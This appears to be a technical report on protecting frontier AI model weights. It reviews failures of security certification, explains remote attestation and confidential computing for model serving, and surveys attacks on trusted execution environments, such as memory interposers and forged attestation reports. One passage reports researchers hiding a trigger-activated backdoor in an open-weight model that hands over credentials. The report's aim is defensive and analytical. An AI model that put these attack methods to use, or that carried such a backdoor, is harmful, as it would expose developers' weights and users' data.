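Products that received more scrutiny therefore had less severe flaws, but hardly fewer of them. Severity matters more for a scheme meant mainly to prevent catastrophic theft. But the comparison doesn't show that scrutiny made the flaws less severe, because vendors may seek high grades mainly for small, simple products, or for products that their best engineers already work on. The study has no group of similar uncertified products, so it can't measure the effect of certification itself.

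The data have other limits. The researchers left smart cards out of the statistics because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. Only two distinct vulnerabilities appeared for smart cards, and one was ROCA. The software also treated whole products as certified, although the target of evaluation might cover only part of a product. The team collected certificates issued under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, but did not compare them with known vulnerabilities. The evidence on FIPS 140 is mostly individual cases. ROCA affected devices with FIPS certificates, and an earlier group of researchers found badly designed random number generators by reading the public documents that accompany the certificates.

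Janovsky and colleagues also read 25 maintenance updates, the documents that extend a certificate to a slightly changed product. All 25 were for products found to have a vulnerability since certification. One vendor had left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. Three years after certification, another fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several vendors argued that a flaw was outside the target of evaluation and gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

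### Authorised organisations that attackers broke into

Assessing a frontier deployment is more like assessing an organisation, whose people and systems change every day, than certifying a product, which usually stays the same.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people through Microsoft's Exchange Online. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, says the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft's office software for government customers, which includes Exchange Online, had a FedRAMP authorisation.

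The attackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. A separate flaw let tokens signed with this key open corporate and government mailboxes too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It had been replacing consumer keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a large outage. Nothing alerted staff that old keys were still active.

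The Board found that other large cloud providers already had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack. Some changed their keys automatically, and Google kept a database of many of the credentials it issued so it could recognise forgeries. An assessor could have checked for such controls, but US government requirements did not consistently call for good practice in managing keys or issuing tokens. An honest and competent assessment against those requirements could therefore have missed the problem.

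The Board recommended that FedRAMP re-examine old authorisations periodically and convene experts for special reviews in high-impact situations. It also wanted providers to give customers security logs at no extra cost, because a customer had discovered the intrusion. State Department staff had written their own alert using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the attackers got the key, but it lacked the logs to settle the question and still had no answer when the Board finished its review.

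In September 2013, the American retailer Target passed its assessment under PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. Less than three months later, in late November, attackers began stealing card numbers from its tills, eventually taking about 40 million. They got into Target's network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Target's monitoring software raised alarms, but staff did not act on them in time.

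Card companies have defended the standard by saying that investigators never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of the breach. This claim is hard to test because investigators know where the attackers got in and look there, and almost any large company breaks some rule on any given day. A fair test would inspect a group of companies that had not suffered a breach just as closely. If those companies broke as many rules, non-compliance would explain little about why breaches happen.

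### Evidence that certification helps

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks. It requires five protections: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, defences against malware, and prompt software updates. In the basic version, a company fills in a questionnaire and an outside assessor reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds hands-on testing. Certificates last a year.

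The government reports that organisations with these controls in place make 92 per cent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Some of this difference may arise because careful companies are more likely to apply for a certificate. Suppose that the certificate has no effect, and that careful companies claim at a rate of 1 per cent a year and careless ones at 10 per cent. If 90 per cent of certified companies are careful but only 20 per cent of the others are, the certified group claims at 1.9 per cent and the rest at 8.2 per cent. Certified companies would then make 77 per cent fewer claims than the others.

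Selection of this kind is unlikely to explain the whole 92 per cent gap. If the controls had no effect, careless companies would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones, even if every certified company were careful and every uncertified one careless. Differences in size and insurance cover could also contribute. Small British companies can receive basic insurance with their certificate, and they may be less attractive targets than companies that buy their own. The scheme probably reduces claims, but by an unknown amount.

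Researchers at Lancaster University avoided the selection problem in 2015 by checking the five controls against 200 known vulnerabilities, and found that the controls fully or partly countered most of them. But this tests the controls rather than certification, since a company could adopt the controls without paying for a certificate, or get certified by answering the questionnaire optimistically without adopting them.

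Certification can also attract less trustworthy applicants. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal was easy to obtain, and dubious sites had more to gain from it. A frontier AI certificate with weak requirements could similarly appeal most to developers with security problems to hide.

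A government could measure the effect properly by offering free certification to a random half of the companies that apply and comparing breaches in the two groups. Nobody appears to have done this. Such a trial would not work for frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers. None of the evidence above concerns attacks by states, but Cyber Essentials is a reasonable model for the lowest levels of protection, where the attackers are opportunists using well-known methods.

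### Which failures could recur in AI deployments?

A popular explanation for these failures is that vendors draw the boundary too narrowly. This explains few of the famous cases.

| Case | Was the flaw inside the boundary? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ROCA | Yes | Evaluators missed a pattern in the keys |
| TPM-FAIL (the certified chip) | Yes | Evaluators missed a leak of a kind that the profile covered |
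| EUCLEAK | Yes | About 80 evaluations missed the same leak |
| Payment terminals | Yes | The terminals did not meet the published criteria |
| Exchange Online | Unclear, because the key belonged to the consumer service | The requirements left out important controls on keys |
| Target | Partly, because the attackers came in through a contractor's account | Staff did not act on alarms two months after the assessment |

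An AI certificate therefore needs to cover the building and staff, but that is not enough. In the chip cases, the certificate covered the right component and expert evaluators still missed the flaw. Repeating the same kind of evaluation did not help. Frontier deployments will have similar equipment and few qualified evaluators, so their evaluations could miss a shared flaw in the same way. Janovsky and colleagues recommend designing evaluation tests that others can repeat, with openly available tools where possible. Replication would help most for standard components such as key servers, which the developer can describe without revealing how its model works.

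Narrow boundaries and convenient assumptions also appear in less famous cases. Janovsky and colleagues describe a network camera whose evaluators accepted the assumption that no attacker could connect a device to the local network. They also cite a study of a certified version of Windows whose evaluation assumed a well-managed, non-hostile user community. An AI developer who assumes that its cloud provider is honest would be making a similarly convenient assumption.

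Weekly changes to serving software will probably make AI certificates go out of date faster than chip certificates. But a developer can correct a flaw in that software within days, while Candid.Technology describes the flaw in existing YubiKeys as unfixable. Accelerators are more like YubiKeys, because a developer who finds a flaw in the silicon may have to keep using the flawed chips for years or replace thousands of them.

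Both old and new certification schemes risk relying on paperwork. A questionnaire can record that a company replaces its keys regularly, but an assessor would have to inspect the keys in use to find one that should have been retired two years earlier. Target had bought monitoring software, which is easy to verify, but the protection depended on people responding to its alerts. Unannounced staged intrusions would reveal the same weakness in an AI deployment.

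The ROCA case also shows why a scheme needs a record of which certified components depend on which others. In June 2017 an Austrian organisation sent EU governments a warning that named two affected products. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty library, and the Estonian government did not learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before elections in which citizens could vote online with them. Software by Janovsky and colleagues later linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those 16. If several developers rent space in one certified facility or use the same accelerator, a frontier scheme will need to identify them all within hours of someone finding a flaw.

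Combining certified components can also create a new flaw. Janovsky and colleagues describe another case, in which a certified smart card contained a certified cryptographic library with two sets of functions. One set was protected against attackers who measure the chip's power use, and the other was faster but unprotected. The card's makers probably used the fast set by mistake. A developer could make a similar mistake with a cloud provider's security features, for example by leaving an encryption option switched off.

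Some of this record applies less directly to frontier AI. A thief can take a stolen smart card or security key to a laboratory and measure it for weeks. A server in a guarded building is harder to reach, though a corrupt technician might manage it. Most of the damage in the Target case came from criminals who wanted to resell what they stole, but few criminal gangs have enough chips to use a large model's weights.

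The biggest difference between these cases and frontier AI is how the flaws were found. Academics and security companies could buy the chips, keys and terminals, test them without asking the vendor, and publish the results. State Department staff could spot the Exchange intrusion because they had logs of their own mailboxes. Nobody can buy a copy of a frontier developer's data centre, and its customers see only the model's outputs. If evaluators of an AI deployment miss a flaw, fewer outsiders could find it, so a scheme might have no publicly known failures only because nobody else can check it. A certifying body could partly make up for this by giving independent researchers the accelerators, firmware and key-management software that certified deployments use, and paying them for the flaws they find.

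## What does a hardware root of trust prove about a model in the cloud?

When a model runs on a cloud provider's machines, neither the developer nor its customers can inspect the servers. They can get some evidence remotely from a security chip in the server, which records what software started there and signs the record. The developer can withhold the key to the weights until the record matches software it has approved. A valid record proves that a genuine chip recorded that software at startup, but not that the deployment is secure.

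### From power-on to the decryption key

The record comes from measured boot, in which each piece of software records the next before starting it. The sequence begins with code that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. This code runs first, so nothing else on the machine can check it. Arm's *Platform Security Model 1.0* (2021), a chip designer's specification for connected devices, describes this fixed part of the root of trust as inherently trusted.

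To measure a piece of software, the machine computes its hash, a short number that changes completely if a single bit of the software changes. Software that starts later could edit an ordinary log file, so a security chip holds one running value instead and updates it at each step:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

If an attacker replaces the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system, the replacement can record a false hash for the operating system. But the firmware has already recorded the replacement's own hash, and no software can remove that entry without restarting the machine. The final value therefore differs from the expected one. Measured boot lets someone elsewhere notice the difference and withhold the key, but it doesn't stop the altered software from running.

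A correct boot record doesn't keep an administrator from copying weights out of memory, so the serving software also runs in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the area's memory and denies access to the hypervisor, the provider's software for dividing one machine among several customers. Intel and AMD make processors that can protect a whole virtual machine this way.

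The weights are encrypted in storage, and a key service holds the key. The exchange below is close to the reference design in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular.

1. The key service sends a random number that it will accept only once, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
2. The software in the protected environment creates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
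3. The hardware signs an attestation report containing the measurements, the random number and the public key.
4. The key service checks the signature. A digital certificate from the chip maker links the signing key to a genuine chip, and a chain of further certificates leads up to the maker's root key, which the service already knows. (These certificates only identify keys and have nothing to do with certifying a deployment.)
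5. The key service compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes it expects from approved software.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report. Only the software holding the private key can open it.

Accelerators complicate this because they are separate chips with their own memory. Some, such as NVIDIA's H100, have a protected mode and produce their own attestation reports, so the key service can check both the processor and the accelerator. Data then moves between the two encrypted. Developers can attach other accelerators to the processor's protected environment, but the data moves unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this approach as "not airtight".

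They also leave out the connections between accelerators. This is a large omission for frontier models, which run across many chips.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a lawyer asks a model running on rented machines to summarise a confidential contract. In an ordinary service, the encryption that protects the request on the internet ends at the service's front-end servers, and administrators inside the service could read the contract from that point on.

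In a service with end-to-end encryption, the lawyer's software first requests the attestation report and makes much the same checks as the key service did. It then encrypts the contract so that only the protected environment can read it. The data centre's other machines forward the request but cannot decrypt it. Software inside the environment decrypts the contract and passes it to the accelerator, which computes the summary using the decrypted weights. The software inside the environment then encrypts the summary before it leaves.

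The developer can therefore use the hardware evidence to decide whether to send the machine the weights, and the lawyer can use the same evidence to decide whether to send it the contract. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting the weights and protecting the contract as independent, and a system can do either without the other. A certificate needs to specify which one it covers.

*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) tested an encrypted exchange with a protected H100 and found that the added delay was negligible for models of about 32 billion parameters or more. Today's largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters and run across many accelerators, and the test doesn't show how much protecting the links between those accelerators would slow them down.

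### Who holds the root?

Everyone who relies on the report has to trust the maker of the chip that signs it. The table shows how this applies to the four usual hosting arrangements.

| Arrangement | Usual holder of the root | Whom the developer must trust | Whom the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | A chip maker, or the developer if it designs its own chips | The chip maker and its own key administrators | The developer and the chip maker |
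| Rented cloud machines | A chip maker, or the cloud provider through its own security chip | The chip maker, and the provider if it holds the root or the keys | The developer and everyone the developer trusts |
| Cloud provider's model platform | The same | The provider, which runs the serving software | The provider and the chip maker |
| Internal use only | The same as in the first two rows | The same as in the first two rows | There is no outside customer |

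A certifying body has to trust the same companies or find a way to test them. It also has to check who wrote the reference values, because a report that matches the wrong values proves nothing useful.

Amazon's Nitro system is an example of a root of trust that belongs to the cloud provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider must guarantee that any such root's private key has not leaked and that the root measures the software correctly. Amazon designed Nitro to keep its own operators out, promises this in its service terms, and had an outside company review the design. That is reasonable evidence that the weights are safe from a bribed technician, who doesn't have the signing key. It is much weaker evidence if the developer fears Amazon itself, for instance because a government might order the company to hand over the weights. Amazon would then be producing the evidence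 about its own conduct.

A root from an independent chip maker helps with that threat only if the key service is independent too. The developer can put the key service in three places:

- **With the cloud provider.** This is the easiest option. But the provider could use the key itself, and an intruder with the developer's administrator account could change the rules for releasing it.
- **On the developer's own server.** This removes both problems, but the developer has to build a secure key service and connect it to the cloud over an outside network.
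- **Inside the protected environment.** The key never leaves the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's 2024 study as requiring this at SL4 and SL5. It is difficult to build because some protected environments have no permanent storage, so the key may exist only while the machine stays on.

The company that checks the reports can also be separate from the company that makes the chips. Cohere sells a protected inference service, and its *Confidential Computing Primer* names Intel Trust Authority as the checker. According to InfoQ (2026), the certificate company DigiCert provides independent attestation alongside some of Google's protected machines. An outside checker makes it harder for a provider to approve its own faulty machines, but it still depends on the chip maker's signatures. When Intel Trust Authority checks an Intel processor, Intel is both maker and checker.

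A model offered on several clouds depends on several roots of trust, but a second root improves security only if an attacker has to defeat both. Anthropic offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and each of those companies has its own system for protected computing. Suppose each root has a 2 per cent chance of failing during a certificate's life, and the failures are independent. If a developer keeps three copies of its weights, each relying on a different root, there is about a 5.9 per cent chance that at least one copy is exposed. If it keeps one copy and an attacker has to defeat two roots to reach it, the chance is 0.04 per cent.

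### What a valid report leaves open

A hash identifies software but doesn't show whether it has flaws. If an attacker exploits a flaw after the software has started, the measurements stay the same and the next report is still valid. If the reference values for a retired version are still accepted, an attacker who controls the server can also start that version, obtain the key, and then break in through a known flaw. The developer therefore has to remove old reference values as carefully as it adds new ones.

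The protected program's measurement usually doesn't show which model is running. The program is usually a general loader, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that one loader can serve many models. Its measurement would be the same for all of them. To identify the model, the loader has to hash the weights and include the result in the report. The evaluator could compare that result with a signed list of hashes for all of the model's files, using a format from OpenSSF, an open-source security group.

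A matching hash doesn't show that a model is safe. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open-weight Alibaba model that made it hand over project credentials when it encountered a trigger, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). If a developer signed a model after such tampering, every check of its hash would succeed. According to the same article, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that testing a model's behaviour can't establish which model it is. An evaluator therefore needs both hash checks and behavioural tests.

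Attestation does not prove that the provider will behave properly. The provider can still shut the service down, reconfigure it, or copy the encrypted weights and keep them in the hope of getting the key later. Attestation also covers only the machines that someone checks, so it would not reveal a forgotten backup of the weights on an ordinary disk.

An attestation report identifies a chip but doesn't reliably show where it is. Response time can give a rough limit. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the answer to a fresh challenge arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 km of the sender. That may establish the country but not the building, and it assumes that the chip itself produced the answer.

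An attestation report cannot prove that the chip's signing key is still secret, because a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one. Attackers with physical access have broken the protections of some of these chips, so trust in a report depends on how well the chip resists such attacks.

### Apple and Google protect users' data

Apple and Google have put these ideas into large consumer services, while the work on protecting weights is less advanced.

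| System | What it mainly protects | Hardware root | Who approves the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute, 2024 | Users' data | Apple's own chips | Apple |
| The same service on Google Cloud, June 2026 | Users' data | Intel, NVIDIA and Google | Apple |
| Google's Private AI Compute, November 2025 | Users' data | Google's Titan chip, with AMD processors | Google |
| Anthropic's research design, June 2025 | Weights and users' data | A trusted platform module in the server | Whoever runs the key server |
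| Weight Custody Manifest, September 2026 | Weights | The makers of the processors and accelerators | The model's builder |

Apple gives outsiders the most to check. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original design, in which an iPhone encrypts each request only to servers whose measurements match a release in a public log. Apple can add to the log but can't remove an entry without detection. It promises to publish each software release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update is available. Researchers can download the releases and run them on a Mac, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

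Apple also considered attackers who could tamper with hardware. Staff photograph each server's components in high resolution at the factory before sealing the server, and several teams check it again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Requests travel through a relay that hides the user's IP address, so an attacker who has compromised one server can't steer a particular person's requests to it.

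In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, and attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. Apple devices trust only software that Apple has approved, so Google owns the machines but does not decide what may run on them. This is the strongest published answer so far to the problem of trusting a cloud provider. But Apple said the full protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview. In July, InfoQ reported that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved, which an evaluator would need to know before visiting a site.

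Google's own service requires more trust in Google. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a user's phone checks the first server it reaches, and that server relies on the machines behind it to check one another's measurements against Google's internal reference values. The models run on Google's own accelerators, which lack a standard trusted execution environment, though Google says they offer comparable protection. Google publishes hashes of the software, and as of November 2025 it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later.

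Ten consultants from the security company NCC Group spent 100 person-days on a review of the system, including 15 on the public summary (NCC Group, 2025). The review excluded the AMD-based platform that isolates the service's processors, so a certificate would need separate evidence for that platform. The reviewers found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' addresses, which could unmask users under certain conditions. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google rated the risk as low because so many people use the system at once. Attestation could not have revealed the leak, because the relay was running the software it was supposed to run.

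### Designs that protect the weights

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a small trusted loader that decrypts weights and requests and passes them to the accelerator. The rest of the serving software runs outside the loader, so engineers can change it often without affecting the secrets. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and an automated build server has then signed.

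Anthropic acknowledges that not all accelerators supported the features the design needs, so it planned to trust its compute providers for physical security and for the hypervisor. Customers would also have to trust a second Anthropic server, which decrypts each request to prepare it for the model. Anthropic called the work early research, and its account alone doesn't show whether any part of the design protects its commercial services today.

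The Weight Custody Manifest covers a different case, where a developer sends its weights to a customer's own machines. OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing, released it as a developer preview in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a key exchange much like the one above. The builder signs the conditions a machine must meet, and a key broker releases the key only to a machine whose processor, and accelerator where required, meets them.

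The public evidence for it is limited. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. The public demonstration runs in a single ordinary program, with invented hardware evidence and a placeholder key. The public test suite has 91 checks, which also use invented root certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of accelerators. Passing them all shows that the program follows its own rules. An evaluator would still have to repeat the test on the machines the builder plans to use.

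OPAQUE also says that a builder can withdraw access later. The builder can easily refuse the next key request, but a machine that has already decrypted the weights can keep using them until it stops or its software checks again. A certificate should therefore state how often the software must renew its permission.

### Connecting a certificate to the running system

An ordinary certificate describes what the evaluator saw on the day of the visit. Attestation could connect it to what runs afterwards if the certifying body listed the measurements of the software it had evaluated. The process would need four steps:

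1. The evaluator reads the source code, builds the software independently and confirms that the result matches the developer's version exactly. Without this step, someone could have slipped extra code into the finished program.
2. The certificate lists the resulting measurements, the hash of the weights, the accepted chips and their minimum firmware versions.
3. The key service releases the weights' key only to machines that match the list, and nobody can change the list without the certifying body's signature.
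4. Machines have to renew their permission regularly, perhaps every day. If the certifying body suspends the certificate, they lose access at the next renewal.

A key service can check more servers than a visiting evaluator can. Suppose a provider has 5,000 servers and an intruder has altered the software on ten of them. An evaluator who inspects 50 servers at random has only about a 10 per cent chance of choosing an altered one. A key service can check all 5,000, but it detects only changes that show up in the measurements.

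Frequent updates would be a problem if every change to the serving software needed a new entry on the list. A small, stable loader like Anthropic's would need fewer entries and let evaluators focus on the software that handles the decrypted weights. The process protects only the encrypted copies. Training ordinarily leaves an unencrypted copy outside the protected environment, so the evaluator would have to confirm that the developer had destroyed it or guarded it separately.

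Some suppliers already offer attestation as audit evidence. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* says that each attestation token identifies the environment, the policy applied and the time of the check. A certifying body could collect such records between visits, but suppliers' formats differ. In August 2026 OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a proposed common format that would also record which tools an AI agent used. OPAQUE sells related products, so its support is no evidence that others will adopt the format.

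Evaluators could also do part of their work inside a trusted execution environment. Attestable Audits, a 2025 prototype from a team at the University of Cambridge, ran standard benchmarks on a Llama model this way. The hardware signs a record that links the scores to the model and the test code, and neither the developer nor the auditor has to reveal its secrets to the other.

The prototype tested how a model behaves, but the same method could also help estimate how long thieves would need to copy the weights. That time depends on how small a copy can be and still be useful, and developers are reluctant to let outsiders experiment on the real files. An evaluator could run compression tests on the files inside a protected environment and take away only the sizes and performance scores. The developer would learn nothing about the evaluator's methods, and the evaluator would not have to rely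 on the developer's figure for the smallest useful size.

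## When do the hardware assumptions fail?

An attestation report is useful only if the chip that signed it behaves as its maker intended. A key service that releases weights on the strength of such a report takes five things for granted:

- Nobody tampers with the machine physically.
- The signing keys that identify the chip and its firmware are secret, and nobody can forge their signatures.
- The machine runs current firmware, and its operator can't return it to an older version with known flaws.
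- The chip leaks nothing useful through a side channel, an indirect signal such as its power use or the pattern of its memory accesses.
- If someone steals a chip's key, the chip maker finds out and revokes it, and everyone who checks reports hears about it.

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers published attacks that defeated the first four assumptions on server processors. The fifth depends on someone noticing that a key has been stolen, since otherwise no one will revoke it.

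### What the chip makers exclude

Most protected cloud machines use one of three technologies. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, and Intel's older SGX protects a single program. All three encrypt memory, but AMD and Intel both acknowledge limits to that encryption. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that "physical vector attacks are out of scope". Intel says its encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against an attacker with physical access. Such an attacker might learn something about the encrypted data, alter it, or replace it with an old copy without the processor detecting the change.

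Firmware developers make similar exclusions. Trusted Firmware-A is open-source startup firmware for Arm processors, which some AI servers use. Its *Generic Threat Model* states that "attacks that require physical access are unlikely in server environments". It rates misuse of the chip's debugging interface as a critical risk in phones and connected devices, but marks it as not applicable to servers. This assumes that data centres are physically secure, which firmware developers cannot check.

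Intel says it published its exclusion in 2021, so a careful buyer could have known about it, but many buyers seem to have overlooked it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEE.fail* that many applications use this hardware to avoid trusting whoever operates the machine, although the chip makers rely on that operator for physical security.

### Four physical attacks

A server's memory sits on removable modules in slots on the motherboard, and encrypted data travels between the modules and the processor. Four attacks exploit this arrangement.

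| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What the researchers broke | Chip makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | Physical access to a memory module, and control of the host software | About $10 | AMD's protected virtual machines | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | The same | About $50 | Reading and writing memory that Intel's SGX protects, and the protection of AMD's virtual machines | Out of scope, and AMD planned no fix |
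| WireTap, 2025 | The same | Up to $1,000 | Secrets that SGX protects, including Intel's attestation keys | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | The same | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation keys, signing keys inside AMD's protected machines, and checks based on NVIDIA's attestation | Out of scope, and AMD planned no fix |

The BadRAM and Battering RAM figures come from SecurityWeek, and the upper figure for WireTap comes from Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025). The last three attacks use an interposer, a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM bypassed the fixes Intel and AMD made after BadRAM, according to KU Leuven, the university where part of the team works. Intel declined to give WireTap and Battering RAM an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which many companies use to decide what to patch.

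*TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on limiting attacks like Battering RAM and TEE.fail, traces both to deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Someone watching the memory traffic can therefore tell when a value repeats, and can sometimes identify it by comparing it with known values. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this because its encryption changed with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up that protection to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A frontier model needs far more than 512 MB, so the old design would not have worked for one.

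TEE.fail matters most for hosted models because it breaks attestation. Earlier work had put the cost of watching a server's memory traffic at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it with second-hand equipment and simple tools. They extracted an Intel processor's key for signing its attestation reports, even though Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a report for any software, even if it ran with no protection.

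The researchers then tested the forged reports on real products. In one test, they passed a check for NVIDIA's protected mode by presenting a report from an accelerator in a different computer, while their own workload ran unprotected. The applications they defeated this way included a front end for a language model. They didn't need to break NVIDIA's chip, because the check relied on Intel's attestation to show that the accelerator was in the right machine.

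The AMD result is narrower but also worrying. AMD's newest processors can hide encrypted memory from the host's software, yet the team still recovered signing keys by watching the memory traffic directly. The program using those keys was written to take the same time whatever the key, the usual defence against timing leaks.

A patch won't solve the problem on machines already in use. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update can't change how current processors encrypt memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected and leaves Intel's position on physical attacks unchanged. Intel offers an integrity mode on newer processors that gives some protection against Battering RAM's method of altering memory, but not against an attacker who only watches memory traffic.

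### Attacks through software

It would be convenient if a locked door were enough, but some of the 2026 attacks don't require anyone to open the server.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack in which a malicious cloud host reads a protected machine's memory and forges its attestation reports. The motherboard's firmware is supposed to lock certain settings when the server starts, but a host that controls the firmware can leave them unlocked. AMD's threat model treats this firmware as untrusted because cloud providers control it, so AMD can't dismiss Fabricked as out of scope the way it dismissed interposer attacks.

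*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack on EPYC Milan, AMD's server processor from 2021. Each chip contains a secret seed from which it derives the keys that sign its reports, and the researchers extracted that seed. The derived key depends on the firmware version, so whoever holds the seed can calculate the key for a newer version and sign reports that list the chip as fully patched. Updating the firmware may prevent another theft, but it can't replace a stolen seed. The only remedy is to stop accepting that chip, and its owner may not know the seed was stolen.

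Signature checks can also fail without a stolen key. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used a weak hash to check microcode, the lowest-level instructions that control a processor. An attacker could get malicious microcode accepted as if AMD had signed it.

Side channels are harder to assess. Two research tools, SNPeek for AMD's protected machines and TDXRay for Intel's, let a host trace how a protected machine uses its memory. AMD says that every technique shown in SNPeek was already known and out of scope, although newer processors have features that address some of them. In PowerHooK, researchers extracted parts of an encryption key by measuring power use through software. AMD responded that this was a new way to exploit known weaknesses. It usually advises developers to write software whose behaviour doesn't depend on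 its secrets, which leaves them responsible for preventing these leaks.

A side channel too slow to copy a model's weights can still leak the key that decrypts them. At one bit per second, copying 0.5 TB of weights would take about 127,000 years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, which developers may guard less carefully because they are encrypted. An outbound bandwidth limit would help only if it also covered the storage that holds those copies.

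### Who has the access these attacks need?

The equipment for all four physical attacks fits within the $1,000 budget of OC1, RAND's weakest class of attacker. Amateurs can therefore afford the attacks, but they can't carry them out because they can't get into the server room or control the host's software. A cloud provider's staff can do both.

| Person | Can plant a device? | Controls the host's software? | What they could try |
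|---|---|---|---|
| Technician acting alone | Yes | Usually not | Little without an accomplice |
| Host administrator acting alone | Usually not | Yes | Side channels, and attacks like Fabricked if they control the firmware |
| Hacker inside the provider's management software | No | Yes | The same as the administrator |
| Supplier of servers or memory | Before delivery | Not normally | Planting a device for someone else to use |
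| Technician and administrator together, or the provider itself | Yes | Yes | Everything above |
| Anyone who buys a processor of the same type | On their own machine | On their own machine | Forging reports, if the key service accepts any genuine chip |

A developer might overlook the last row. Chuang and colleagues needed physical access to an Intel processor, but it did not have to be the victim's. If a key service releases the key to the weights to any machine with a valid Intel report, an attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and use it to forge a report. Guards at the cloud provider's building would not prevent this attack.

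A key service can prevent this by accepting only a list of specific processors at known sites. Intel similarly advises that a platform's owner can show which machines it controls by identifying their certificates. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain services have started to use such lists or to check where the hardware is, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) is a research proposal on the same problem. Without a list, the physical assumption has to hold for every chip of that type anywhere in the world, including those in the attacker's hands, rather than only for the machines in certain buildings.

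When a model runs on rented machines, the security of the chip depends on the security of the building. Attestation reports assume that the building is secure. A certificate that covers the software and cites those reports has no basis for that assumption unless it also covers the building.

### What SL5 asks of accelerators

The accelerators matter as well as the processor, because they hold the weights most of the time. The SL5 draft calls for an accelerator that protects the model even when an attacker compromises the host, intercepts data between chips, or attacks the hardware itself. The last requirement directly contradicts the chip makers' threat models.

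NVIDIA's H100 accelerator does not encrypt its memory or the direct links between accelerators, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the weights stay protected in the processor, in the accelerator and on the links between them.

The SL5 draft's *Security Architecture Overview* lists what is still missing. The comparison below uses Blackwell.

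| What the SL5 draft asks for | What Blackwell offers |
|---|---|
| A built-in root of trust with its own identity and attestation | An attestation report, which a remote party checks together with the processor's |
| The accelerator itself decides whether the host can read its memory | Isolation that depends on the processor's protected environment |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Yes |
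| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | Physical attacks are outside the threat model |
| A check that only authorised code runs | A check that depends on the processor's protected environment |
| Defence against harmful combinations of authorised operations | None |

The main weakness is the dependence on the processor, since TEE.fail and Fabricked both attack processors. An accelerator that relies on a processor to determine which machine to trust can give the weights to the wrong one, even if the accelerator itself has no flaws. Chuang and colleagues' borrowed report shows how this can go wrong, although their experiment did not attack Blackwell.

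The last row concerns an attacker who can run only approved programs but chooses their order. The attacker could steal data by running one approved program that copies it to a buffer, then another that sends the buffer out. The SL5 draft suggests two ways to prevent this. The first is a research design called Ascend-CC, in which the processor is not trusted and the accelerator's firmware checks the sequence of tasks. The second is to combine all the operations into a few large programs and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or together. The second needs no help from the chip maker but makes the developer's engineering harder.

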